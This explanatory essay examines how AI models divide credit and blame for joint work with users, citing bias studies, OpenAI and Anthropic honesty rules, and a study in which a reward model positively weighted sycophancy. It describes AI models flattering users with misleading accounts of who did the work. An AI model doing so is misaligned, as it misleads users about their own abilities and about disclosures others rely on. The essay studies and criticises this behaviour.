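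*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models favour themselves. The researchers told models that they had succeeded or failed at a management task, then had them rate from 1 to 7 how far internal factors explained the result. The score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. A model that answered 7 after success and 3 after failure would score 0.57, and GPT-4o averaged 0.59.

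GPT-4o had no partner in the task, so it could take the credit without denying it to anyone. Although this looks like the opposite of giving credit away, the result doesn't show what the model would have told a user who had done half the work.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied how partners divide credit and blame for joint results. Two partners each chose how far to venture for a reward, knowing that going further made a predator more likely to catch them. The average of their choices decided the outcome. Afterwards, each partner divided the credit for a success or the blame for a failure on a scale from 0 to 1.

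People claimed 0.081 more of the credit than of the blame. When two copies of the model Llama-3.3-70B were paired, the difference was 0.031, so the model favoured itself less than people did. But neither copy was talking to a user who might rate its answer. A model that claims a fair share in this game could still give its share of the credit to a user who returns to say they won a grant, so the transcript test varies the listener.

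### When tact becomes misleading

An assistant that replies "Congratulations, that's wonderful news!" leaves out its own contribution but makes no claim about why the user won. Most people would call this tact. "It came down to your skill" does give a cause, and in the grant winner's case that cause is wrong.

Some statements fall between these because they are true but leave something out. "Your facts about the project were essential" is accurate, and a user who remembers the drafting will understand it correctly, but one who has forgotten where the argument came from might conclude that only the facts mattered.

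An omission is misleading when it is likely to leave the user with a false belief that affects what they do, so whether congratulations are harmless depends on the situation.

| What the user says | Is "Congratulations, that's wonderful news!" enough? |
|---|---|
| "We got the grant!" | Yes, because the user is sharing good news |
| "Was it my argument that won it?" | No, because it avoids the question |
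| "I'll write the next one alone, since I'm clearly good at this" | No, because the user may be relying on a mistake |
| "I have to declare how I used AI" | No, because other people will rely on the answer |

In the third case, the assistant could say that the user's knowledge of the project was a strength, and that they might want to practise finding a central argument, since the assistant supplied that last time. This is kind as well as accurate, and more useful than a percentage.

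A tester can check whether a reply misleads users by measuring what they believe. Participants would estimate their own share of the credit, read the reply and estimate it again. If the record supported 30% and their average estimate rose from 50% to 70%, the reply would have made their overestimate worse, even if every sentence in it was true. If plain congratulations left the estimate at 50%, the assistant would have missed a chance to correct the overestimate but wouldn't have added to it.

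OpenAI's published rules for its models also distinguish tact from deception, though the rules discussed here don't specifically address credit for joint work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" among them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI as wanting its models to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

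Both rules rank above what OpenAI calls guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), customisation and personalisation should never override anything above that level. So a cheerful personality setting, or a memory that the user enjoys compliments, would not justify a false account of who did the work.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and caring. It says Claude should be diplomatic without being dishonest, and it treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a breach of honesty. By that standard, a model can simply congratulate a user who is only sharing the news, but not one who asks whose argument won.

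People disagree about white lies. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz describes a strict personal code that allows false statements in only a few situations, such as a game where everyone has agreed to allow lying. He accepts that many good people are less strict. Over-crediting a user could come close to the game exception only if the user remembered who had done the work.

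OpenAI also tests whether its models follow its rules, using a set of evaluations that Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Transcripts of joint successes would fit into such a set.

Testing is necessary because a written rule doesn't guarantee that training will reward the right behaviour. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model use Claude's constitution to choose between replies. They fitted a reward model to those choices, with a separate weight for each type of behaviour. Sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it.

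The researchers also built a version that could not positively weight any behaviour on a list of undesirable ones. A developer could add over-crediting to such a list, but would have to define it as giving the user more credit than the record supports, or the entry would suppress deserved credit too.
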